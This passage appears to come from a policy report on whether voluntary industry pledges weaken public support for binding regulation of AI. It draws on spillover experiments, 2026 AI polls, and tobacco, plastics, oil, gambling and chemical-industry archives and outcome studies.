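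In New Zealand, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took part in a similar experiment. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that reading about the importance of individual action reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture but was less likely to reduce their support for policies to protect biodiversity.

However, other researchers found in *Moderating spillover* that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the researchers described the policy as a financial cost to individuals rather than to industry.

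That condition matters for AI because a carbon tax raises household bills, while a law requiring safety tests imposes its costs on developers first. Telling users to check a chatbot's answers may therefore weaken support for such a law less than an energy-saving checklist weakens support for a carbon tax. The difference would shrink if opponents convinced users that the law would make AI products worse or more expensive.

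### Changing individuals or changing the system

Chater and Loewenstein (2022) used findings like these in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* to criticize public policy more broadly. They distinguish *i-frame* (individual) interventions, which help people make better choices within existing rules, from *s-frame* (system) interventions, which change the rules, prices or institutions. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an i-frame response teaches users to verify what it tells them, while an s-frame response requires the developer to test for such advice.

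Chater and Loewenstein had long believed that cheap interventions aimed at individuals could solve many social problems. They came to think this approach had misdirected behavioural policy, because the interventions often achieved little and attention to them could reduce support for changes to the system. On this view, companies that benefit from existing rules have a reason to pay for campaigns aimed at consumers.

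Their article drew many published responses. Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, objected that the two frames are unhelpful for thinking about policy and that the argument ignores politics, since systemic policies require laws. Newell, Vigouroux and Greenwell argued that chances for systemic reform are rare and that measures aimed at individuals can prepare the ground for it. Some practitioners deny that they meant such measures to replace taxes or regulations, and say they aimed to bring behavioural research into ordinary policymaking. In their reply, Chater and Loewenstein counted Hallsworth, Sunstein and Thaler among those who thought their concerns misplaced or exaggerated, but said that far more responses supported the central idea.

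Thaler's political point is the hardest to answer with experiments. Participants in the carbon tax studies could choose the tax, so the default could draw support away from it. Where a legislature would never pass the tax, the default doesn't displace it, just as an AI pledge doesn't displace a bill that could not pass. But an accident can suddenly make legislation possible, and people who have spent years hearing that users are responsible may then be slower to demand a law. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test that.

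### No experiment has tested AI pledges directly

There appears to be no published randomized experiment on whether hearing about an AI company's safety pledge makes people want less regulation. The evidence from bottles, insecticides and carbon taxes may not apply to AI, because AI is a more prominent issue and people have different reasons to trust or distrust the companies involved.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to testing whether pledges weaken support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with three randomly varied features: whether the goal was innovation or safety, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national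 or international.

Whether a proposal prioritised safety or innovation had by far the largest effect on participants' choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that prioritised safety. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but this effect was about a quarter as large, and they had no clear preference on AI in the workplace. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Even proposals with the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

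This suggests that many people care more about whether a proposal puts safety first than about who enforces it. A company pledge might therefore satisfy some of them if they believed it was about safety. That is only an inference, because Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of future regulation and did not tell participants that companies had already promised to act.

Their survey is also relevant to whether a pledge could reduce support for a law by making people trust the companies more. They found no significant association between support for AI regulation and trust in either technology firms or government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), by contrast, found that people with more trust in the government supported both softer and stronger AI regulation, and that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. Both results are correlational, so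 neither can show what would happen if a pledge changed people's trust.

### What AI polls asked in 2026

American polls show strong support for binding rules. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results and full wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents preferred required review of advanced AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, with 14% unsure. Support for required review was 70% among Democrats and 62% among both Republicans and independents.

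The question said that under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models", while under required review they would have to submit the models before releasing them. It gave no arguments for or against either option, though the two previous questions had given arguments for and against government testing. It also did not mention any promises by companies, so respondents were comparing a requirement with an option that is weaker than an actual commitment to be tested.

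Another question included an argument for company-led standards (companies know the technology best) and one for government-led standards (AI could endanger the public and national security). Respondents preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%.

The largest margin was 78% to 8%, for mandatory safeguards over an option called "no regulation", under which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The "no regulation" option also ruled out any additional regulation of AI producers, while the safeguards were presented as a way to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A respondent could therefore easily have chosen the safeguards and still thought that users should answer for how they use AI.

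The AI Policy Institute designed and ran its own survey, using paid online panels that people choose to join. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the results, compares eight versions of the question about federal oversight. A majority supported oversight in every version, but support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Younger voters were less certain, and 50% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review.

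A week later, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults at its own expense. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought regulations proposed by AI companies were primarily designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were primarily designed to protect the public. Another 15% said the motives were equally mixed, and 33% were unsure or lacked the information to say. The question did not cover voluntary pledges. But if people view pledges with the same suspicion, the Swiss finding on credibility suggests that pledges would do little to reduce support for a law.

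In the same poll, 89% supported mandatory publication of safety test results, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. The published answers to the question on test results don't include a "not sure" category. Verasight did report that category when it asked who should have the final say in a dispute about safety, and 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Many people who support a safety measure when a pollster names it probably have no settled view about how to enforce it.

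Ipsos polled Americans about the White House commitments soon after they were made in July 2023. *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reports that most people supported the commitments, and most also wanted them to be more than voluntary, so most evidently did not see the pledge as a reason to do without a law. Many distrusted both the companies' ability to develop AI responsibly and the government's ability to regulate it.

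### Why high support does not rule out an effect

A poll can measure how many people want a law, but measuring a pledge's effect also requires knowing how many would have wanted the law without the pledge. Suppose a poll finds that 65% of voters prefer required review. If 75% would have preferred it had AI companies never promised anything, pledges lowered support by 10 points, about as much as Malhotra and his colleagues reported for the public. If the figure without pledges would have been 65%, they had no effect, and if it would have been 60%, they raised support.

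Respondents may also not know about the pledges. If only one voter in five had heard of them and support for regulation among those voters fell by 10 points, overall support would fall by 2 points. A survey of 1,000 people could not reliably detect a drop that small. The drop could still matter, because the voters who follow AI policy closely may include most of those who would write to a legislator or join a campaign.

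A majority can keep telling pollsters that they want a law while caring less about whether one passes. Rating support on a scale of 0 to 100 takes almost no effort, whereas the campaigners in the economic models have to spend time and money. A pledge could lead campaigners to spend less of both without changing the level of support that polls report.

The AI Policy Institute and Verasight also conducted their 2026 surveys before the White House accord of 29 September, so their results cannot show how it affected opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives answers to the same core questions from two rounds, February to March and June to July, each with about 1,300 adults. A comparable round after the accord would show whether opinion had changed, but not why, because the resignation at Anthropic and the security disclosures that September could have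 raised support for regulation while the accord lowered it.

A survey experiment would separate those causes. Researchers could describe the accord accurately to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone whether they support two laws, one making the accord's promises compulsory and one going further. They could tell some respondents how many leading developers had signed, and others what the accord left out. To learn whether the accord affects legislation, they would need to recruit campaigners and legislative staff as well as voters, because the largest effect in the earlier experiments, and the least tested, was on the people most committed to a law.

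## Company archives from tobacco, packaging, oil and gambling

Experiments can show that a pledge or a campaign changes people's minds, but not why a company chose it. Internal papers written at the time are the most direct evidence of what managers hoped to gain from a voluntary measure, and of what the company knew while it was telling the public something else. Tobacco companies' papers include explicit plans to use voluntary codes to hold off laws. The papers from plastics and oil companies are better evidence of what the firms knew than of what they wanted from legislators. Gambling companies' papers have mostly stayed private.

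### How private papers become public

Most of these papers became public through lawsuits. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. The documents usually stay private until someone files them in court or a settlement requires their release. After American states sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s, settlements in 1998 required the companies to publish millions of pages.

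In 1999 the US Justice Department sued the tobacco industry under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006 and ordered the companies to publish statements correcting decades of deception on subjects including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. After years of appeals, the first statements appeared on prime-time television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. Kessler's ruling is stronger evidence than a collection of quotations because the companies had a chance to explain the documents used against them and to produce others.

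Internal papers can also reveal who wrote an apparently independent report. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published two versions of a report concluding that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Opponents of advertising restrictions cited it in legislative hearings. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) found, from company documents and court testimony, that the company had written both versions. The American tobacco industry's trade association had also helped arrange for the report's named editor, a marketing professor, to present the findings to Congress.

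However, a memo is evidence of what its author thought, which may not be what the company decided. It is even weaker evidence of why legislators voted as they did, since a public affairs manager who reports that a campaign defeated a bill may be trying to protect next year's budget.

### Tobacco

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. That April the leading manufacturers announced a voluntary advertising code. It barred unproven health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. The code's administrator could fine a company up to $100,000 for a violation, but a company could avoid the fines by leaving the code. Lorillard left in 1966.

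In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal document that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". The industry publicly denied that nicotine was addictive for another three decades.

The code did not prevent legislation. Congress required health warnings on all packs in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising from television and radio in a 1969 act, as *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China* notes in a comparison of national laws. But the 1965 law was weaker than the FTC's proposal. It required no warnings in advertisements and barred the FTC and the states from requiring them until 1969.

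The code may have helped the industry get this weaker law, but there are other explanations. Tobacco-growing states had senior members in Congress, and the manufacturers had skilled lobbyists. A warning on the pack also helped the companies in court, because it let them argue that smokers knew the risk.

Documents from other countries more directly connect voluntary measures to the threat of legislation. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, describes a British American Tobacco memo about a 1969 meeting in Hamburg. The memo predicted warning labels, tar limits, filter standards and advertising restrictions. At the meeting, the chairman of the West German research institute's board made clear that manufacturers would give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great. Firms in Maxwell and colleagues' economic model behave similarly,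 conceding only as much as the threat requires.

The law West Germany passed in 1974 banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. This was far less than the industry had expected or medical campaigners had wanted, and roughly what the manufacturers had been prepared to give up. Their readiness to compromise may have kept the law narrow, but policymakers already favoured self-regulation and individual choice, so they might have passed a narrow law anyway.

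*The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a 1995 letter about agreeing on a voluntary marketing code that companies could use "as a demonstration of responsibility with Government". In 2000, after the health minister had discussed an advertising ban with American officials, the industry planned to approach the ministry informally and suggest programmes to prevent youth smoking. The companies would first work out among themselves which marketing practices they could give up, preferably voluntarily, and keep a list of "reasonable concessions" ready in case of legislation. They hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for many years. Lebanon did not ban tobacco advertising until 2011.

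Indian companies promoted a voluntary code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994. According to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*, a British American Tobacco manager in London guided the code's drafting, with advice from executives at R.J. Reynolds and Rothmans. The Indian industry's institute said it wanted to work with the country's advertising standards council but rejected the council's proposal, which would have banned celebrity testimonials. The institute would have had less reason to refuse this stricter version if the industry had only wanted credible self-regulation. India passed a broad advertising ban in 2003. Both countries got their laws roughly a decade late, but the companies were lobbying throughout, and nobody can say how much of the delay the codes caused.

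From the 1980s the industry also paid for programmes to discourage young people from smoking. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, concluded from internal documents that the companies had started these programmes to head off legislation. The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults and left out its health dangers and the role of advertising. The researchers found no evidence that the programmes reduced smoking among young people.

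Later work on the documents found further political uses for these programmes. *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris, lists several, including improving the industry's image, winning allies among policymakers, providing a defence in lawsuits and drawing money away from programmes that worked. *Harmful Marketing* describes another campaign, which asked parents to stop their children from smoking. The companies introduced it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people. They never intended it to reach parents, and used it to reassure political leaders that regulation was unnecessary.

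Cigarette companies have long maintained that they don't want children to smoke, but *Bringing you the best*, a history of tobacco sponsorship in cricket, reports that in 1956 a market research firm advised Britain's Imperial Tobacco to use cigarette advertising to try to recruit people aged roughly 15 to 23. That advice came from a contractor, decades before the industry's youth programmes, so it doesn't establish what those programmes were for. The industry's defence is also stronger for some measures than for others, and checking buyers' ages is one of the stronger cases. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supports age checks through a programme called We Card, which could plausibly reduce sales to minors even if the company also wants the political credit. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* lists We Card alongside changes that the 1998 settlement forced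 on the company, such as an end to paid product placement. The paper also warns that presenting tobacco as a responsible choice for adults may make it more attractive to adolescents.

Even the binding restrictions of 1998 left companies free to move their spending. American tobacco advertising spending rose 22.3% the following year, to $8.24 billion, with increases of 73% in newspapers and 63.8% in direct mail.

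### Packaging and plastics

From the early 1950s, makers of throwaway bottles and cans faced possible laws against their products. Vermont banned the sale of beer in non-returnable bottles in 1953, and that year packaging and drinks companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation. Oregon passed the first modern bottle-deposit law in 1971. Under such laws, customers pay a few cents extra for each container and get the money back when they return it, so shops and bottlers have to handle the empties. Keep America Beautiful's best-known television advertisement also appeared in 1971, with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it."

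The evidence about what the organisation's founders intended is mostly circumstantial. Companies that funded it also fought deposit bills, and it suited them that the organisation blamed the people who dropped the bottles. But litter was a real problem, and many volunteers joined to clean it up. A company could have wanted both cleaner roads and fewer deposit laws.

Some deposit laws passed despite the campaign. In 1976, voters approved them in Michigan and Maine and rejected them in Massachusetts and Colorado. People in all four states had seen the same national advertising, so it can't explain why the results differed. Local spending by bottlers and retailers, who campaigned hard against the proposals, is a more likely explanation. About ten states have deposit laws today, and Congress has never passed a national one.

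By the late 1980s, American cities and states were also considering bans on some plastic packaging, and the plastics industry responded by promoting recycling. The Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that supports lawsuits against oil companies, gathered internal papers from this period in a 2024 report, *The Fraud of Plastic Recycling*. The Center for Climate Integrity's *New Report Makes the Case for Legal Action* (2024) quotes several of them:

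- An industry report from the 1980s described recycling as something that "merely prolongs the time until an item is disposed of".
- In 1992 an employee of Eastman Chemical thought it more likely that the industry would realise it was "not going to recycle our way out" of the problem.
- In 1994 an Exxon employee told staff of the American Plastics Council, a trade association, that the company was "committed to the activities, but not committed to the results".
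- In 1995 a member of the council's staff noted that growing supplies of new plastic would undercut the price of recycled plastic.

The employee's 1994 remark about recycling demonstration projects could mean that Exxon wanted the publicity and didn't care whether recycling worked, or only that the company would fund trials without guaranteeing their outcome. The report's quotations were chosen to support legal action, and a reader would need the surrounding correspondence to tell which meaning was intended. Some of this knowledge was public. The founding director of the Vinyl Institute, another trade association, told a conference in 1989 that recycling "does not solve the solid waste problem".

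The quotations are good evidence that people in the industry doubted recycling could work on a large scale while their companies were promoting it. They are weaker evidence for the Center for Climate Integrity's other claim, that the promotion stalled legislation, because none of the quotations in its announcement mentions a bill.

The plastics industry's main reply is that the evidence is out of date. Ross Eisenberg of the trade group America's Plastic Makers said the report relied on "outdated, decades-old technologies" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). He pointed to the group's voluntary goal that all American plastic packaging should be "reused, recycled, recovered by 2040".

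California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued ExxonMobil in September 2024, alleging that it had encouraged people to buy plastic by promising that it would be recycled. ExxonMobil replied that "advanced recycling", which breaks plastic down into raw materials, works and that the company had processed more than 60 million pounds of waste this way. California handles about 10 billion pounds of plastic a year, according to Michigan Public (2024), so ExxonMobil's total to date was about 0.6% of the state's plastic for one year. ExxonMobil also says that it followed governments' lead in promoting recycling, according to the Daily Journal's *ExxonMobil faces dual legal battles claiming plastics deception* (2025). It is reasonable to point out that others believed in recycling too, but that doesn't answer the claim that the company had private reasons to doubt it.

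The case has not yet reached a verdict. A federal judge sent it back to state court in February 2025, and that September another federal ruling let four environmental groups proceed with part of a similar suit (Center for Climate Integrity, *Plastics deception case against Exxon wins key ruling*, 2025). ExxonMobil has sued Bonta for defamation in Texas. In February 2026 a judge there let that suit continue, partly because Bonta had asked for campaign contributions in an email accusing the company of lying. Bonta filed a notice of appeal, and his office said it was still pursuing the original case (Hair, *Exxon can sue California’s AG for defamation over recycling comments, judge rules*, 2026).

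Baltimore's suit against PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and others over plastic litter failed in the summer of 2026. Judge Audrey Carrión ruled that companies selling lawful products should not be liable "because others are misusing the products in an unlawful manner" (Winters, 2026, *Plastic pollution is putting an old legal doctrine to a new test*). Her reasoning placed responsibility on the people who litter, as Keep America Beautiful's advertisement had in 1971, though she was applying public nuisance law and the advertisement need not have influenced her.

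Some places have still adopted binding rules on packaging. California has a strict law to reduce plastic packaging waste. Seventeen other states and a trade group sued in June 2026 to block its enforcement, according to LAist's *17 states and trade group sue California over plastics packaging law* (2026).

### Oil

Oil companies faced the threat of limits on greenhouse gas emissions, beginning with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set targets for industrialised countries. Mobil argued against the treaty in *The New York Times* through advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like editorials. One from 1997 proposed that governments "encourage and promote voluntary actions by industry and citizens" instead of imposing binding rules while scientists learned more. Another, from 2000, called energy conservation prudent but warned against regulation that might prove wasteful.

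In July 2000, BP's chief executive, John Browne, launched a $200 million campaign to rebrand the company as "beyond petroleum". For the campaign, staff at the advertising firm Ogilvy & Mather devised a calculator for an individual's carbon emissions, according to OpenMind's *Deconstructing the carbon footprint*. *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004), a BP advertisement from the campaign, told readers that everyone in the world has a carbon footprint and invited them to work out their household's. It also offered to show how BP was reducing its own.

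The historian of science Geoffrey Supran explained in WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023) that the ecologist William Rees coined "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s. BP seems to have coined, or at least popularised, "carbon footprint" in a campaign that cost more than $100 million a year.

The published account of the calculator's origins describes a rebranding exercise and does not mention a bill that BP wanted to stop. Some of BP's private messages do show that it wanted to influence the wider debate on climate policy. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that Browne suggested wording for the title of "Wedges", an influential scientific paper on cutting emissions with existing technology. His climate adviser sent the researchers a rewritten version ("Chaps, I have had a go"), which they did not accept. BP then used the paper's ideas to promote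 efficiency and natural gas. The messages are not evidence that BP invented the carbon footprint to shift blame onto its customers.

Exxon's internal papers contain clearer evidence of private knowledge. In 1978 one of its scientists, James Black, told the company's management committee that burning fossil fuels was the only readily identifiable source that fitted the observed increase in carbon dioxide. A 1982 memo linked this increase to "Exxon's major business".

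In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) compared how ExxonMobil wrote about climate change for different readers. They collected 180 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications and 76 advertorials from *The New York Times*. To select the advertorials, they read 1,448 and kept those that took a position on climate change.

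Their first measure was a frequency score, which divides a word's rate in one set of documents by the sum of its rates in both sets. When advertorials are compared with internal papers, a word that appears only in the advertorials scores 1, and a word that appears only in the internal papers scores 0. "Demand" appeared 40 times in about 34,000 words of advertorials and 21 times in about 70,000 words of internal papers. Those rates are 11.7 and 3.0 per 10,000 words, so its score is 11.7 / (11.7 + 3.0), or 0.80.

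| Term | Advertorials, per 10,000 words | Internal papers, per 10,000 words | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (to) meet | 19.0 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| risk(s) | 14.4 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| demand | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| consumers | 6.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| voluntary | 5.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| fossil fuel | 2.6 | 20.6 | 0.11 |

Supran and Oreskes also tested whether each difference was larger than chance would produce, used an algorithm to find groups of words that tend to occur together, and read the advertorials to see how the words formed arguments. They concluded that the advertorials presented climate change as a result of consumers' demand for energy, and the company as merely meeting that demand, while the internal and academic papers more often attributed climate change to fossil fuels. The solutions in the advertorials emphasised efficiency and what customers could do. One advertorial from 2007 suggested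 using electricity wisely and improving gas mileage.

The word "risk" also became more common, appearing three times in the advertorials published before Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of 1999 and 46 times in those published afterwards. Supran and Oreskes compare this with the tobacco industry, where Reynolds told new employees in a 1996 training manual to call smoking "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause". Admitting a risk let a company say later that it had warned its customers, without conceding that its product caused harm.

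Genre probably explains part of the difference in vocabulary. Advertisements in most industries mention customers, and scientists writing about carbon dioxide will naturally mention fossil fuels. The periods also differ, since the internal papers end in 2002 and the advertorials run to 2009. Word counts can therefore show a consistent pattern in what the company told the public, but not that anyone planned it. Herbert Schmertz, who ran Mobil's public affairs from 1969 to 1988 and pioneered its advertorials, did choose words deliberately. He advised companies to "grab the good words" for themselves and leave their opponents with the bad ones. His advice is evidence of a general method, but he left before most of the debate on climate laws.

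ExxonMobil has suggested that Mobil, not the merged company, was responsible for advertisements casting doubt on climate science. Supran and Oreskes found that advertorials from both cast such doubt. They accept that consumer demand is a real cause of emissions but object to how heavily the advertorials emphasised it.

More documents came out in 2026 in filings by the Massachusetts attorney general, described in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026). *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), a critic's account, quotes testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist who had worked on ExxonMobil's project to make fuel from algae. Asked about a press release presenting the fuel as a workable climate solution, Weissman said that its clauses were "patently false" and that he had told the company so. The purpose, according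 to an internal memo, was to make consumers believe that ExxonMobil was "committed to helping solve climate change". This is unusually direct evidence of knowledge and motive, but the stated audience was consumers, not Congress.

The United States passed no law limiting emissions across the economy in these years. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the US government rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. BP's footprint advertisements first appeared in 2004, so they played no part in that rejection. They might have helped defeat an emissions bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate, though the industry was also lobbying against the bill directly and the country was in a recession.

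The effect of the argument about demand is easier to trace in court. California cities had sued five oil companies for climate damages, and in 2018 Chevron's lawyer argued in the companies' defense that energy use drives emissions and that "it's the way people are living their lives". The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to blame those who "supplied what we demanded". According to Supran and Oreskes, the tobacco industry used consumer choice in the same two ways. It called smoking a freedom in its advertising, and in court it blamed smokers for choosing to smoke.

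### Gambling, with a note on alcohol

In 2014, while British politicians were debating limits on gambling advertising and on fast betting machines, four large bookmakers formed the Senet Group to promote responsible gambling. They promised to stop advertising some offers on television before 9pm and launched a campaign with the slogan "When the fun stops, stop." Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022) later tested the slogan in a randomised online experiment in which people could bet real money, and found that it did not reduce how much they bet.

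There is little documentary evidence of what the bookmakers privately expected from the campaign. The best evidence from inside a gambling company's responsible gambling programme comes from Australia, where a royal commission used its legal powers in 2021 to examine the casino operator Crown Melbourne. Crown had advertised its approach to problem gambling as the best in the world. The commission found that this was untrue and that staff had often let people gamble for very long periods without intervening. These findings don't prove that Crown made the claim to forestall a law. The state government then required the casino's customers to use a card that tracks their play and enforces limits on the machines.

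British companies did not avoid regulation either. The government cut the maximum stake on the betting machines from £100 to £2 in 2019. That summer the five largest companies promised to raise their voluntary contributions for research and treatment from 0.1% to 1% of revenue. A compulsory levy replaced the voluntary system in 2025, so if the promise delayed the levy, it did so by at most six years. The industry replies that most people gamble without harm and that stricter limits push customers towards illegal sites. Both claims could be true even though the industry's slogan doesn't work.

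Alcohol companies use similar messages. Smith, Cukier and Jernigan (2014) examined American magazine advertisements and found that 87% carried a message about drinking responsibly, but none defined what that meant. Scotland passed a law in 2012 setting a minimum price for alcohol, but it did not take effect until 2018. The delay was due to a whisky trade association's lawsuit, not a campaign about responsible drinking.

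### Archives open mainly where companies were sued

The four industries are a biased sample, because people sue companies they already suspect of deception. Suppose 100 industries adopted voluntary measures, ten of them to stall a law, and only those ten ended up in court. Every open archive would then contain a plan to stall, even though the other 90 industries were sincere. The tobacco papers prove that companies have used voluntary codes to stall laws, but they can't show how common this is.

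The documents within each archive are also selected. Companies can usually withhold their lawyers' advice, and employees who expect a lawsuit may avoid writing things down. Lawyers and campaigners then tend to publish the most damaging pages of what remains. An honest discussion of whether a programme would work is less likely to reach a newspaper than a cynical remark about it. Missing records hide guilty companies' motives, while selective publication makes companies look guiltier than they were. Simply discounting everything in an archive can't correct for both biases, because they run in opposite directions.

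Companies can't be assumed to have acted in good faith just because their internal documents are private. Gambling companies may look less calculating than cigarette companies partly because fewer courts have read their memos. Fewer oil company documents may also become public in future. The US Supreme Court has taken up a dispute that could decide whether states and cities can sue oil companies in state courts over greenhouse gas emissions, according to Law360's *Alito Explains Recusal But Says It Shouldn't Become Practice*. If the companies win, many of those suits would end before discovery, and the companies' internal papers would stay private.

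## Outcome studies of industries that regulated themselves

Company archives can show why managers made a promise, but finding out whether it reduced harm requires outcome data. Some of the best data come from American factories. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Within two years, Congress passed a law requiring US manufacturers to report their toxic releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory since 1987. Researchers needed these mandatory reports to check what the best-studied voluntary schemes achieved.

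### Comparing members with non-members

An industry's emissions often fall for reasons unrelated to a pledge, such as new equipment, new laws or a recession. If researchers only compared emissions before and after the pledge, they would attribute the whole drop to it. They therefore subtract the change among similar companies that did not join, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If members' emissions fall by 30% and non-members' by 20%, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points.

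Comparing members with non-members works only if members would otherwise have followed the same path as non-members. Careful companies may be more likely to join, which makes a scheme look better than it is. But a firm with a poor record may also join to get advice or protection from criticism, and if it has unusual trouble improving, it makes the scheme look worse than it is. Researchers can't know in advance which way this *self-selection* will bias their results.

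*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a study of chemical plants by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes one remedy. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it costs Dow less to join a scheme whose members agree to reduce pollution at all their plants. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore check whether plants like the one in Louisiana became cleaner when events elsewhere led their owners to join the scheme. This method, called *instrumental variables*, fails if engineers in New Jersey pass on what they learned to their colleagues in Louisiana.

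### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the American chemical industry, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry fell through the 1980s, from 30% to 14% by 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association required all of its roughly 180 member companies to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

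The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

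King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they worked out how much a plant would normally release given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

Large firms, well-known firms and firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The evidence that members did worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that they did no better. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, which would have made them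 seem to pollute more than they did.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) extended the data to 2001, covered 3,278 plants and used instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the scheme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. However, an early draft of the paper reported no average effect in most tests and an increase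 in only some. We can therefore be fairly confident that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution in these years, but less confident that it increased it.

The results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join, the estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% on the same baseline. Even the lower figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

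One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine emissions do neither. King and Lenox also point out that fishermen who agree on a catch limit are protecting the fish they live on, whereas the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can try to improve without reducing pollution. The scheme seems to have protected that reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less damage to the others after the scheme began.

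Critics blamed the absence of outside checks, and the association eventually required third-party certification. King, who had argued for independent checks, wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the requirement took effect in 2005 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, so a plant could pass without reducing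 its emissions.

Responsible Care probably did not hold off much environmental law at first. Michael Givel, whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, concluded from once-confidential documents that the association had meant the program as publicity to stave off regulation. But in 1990, a year after the launch, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require strict controls on hazardous air pollutants.

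### The 33/50 programme and lighter enforcement

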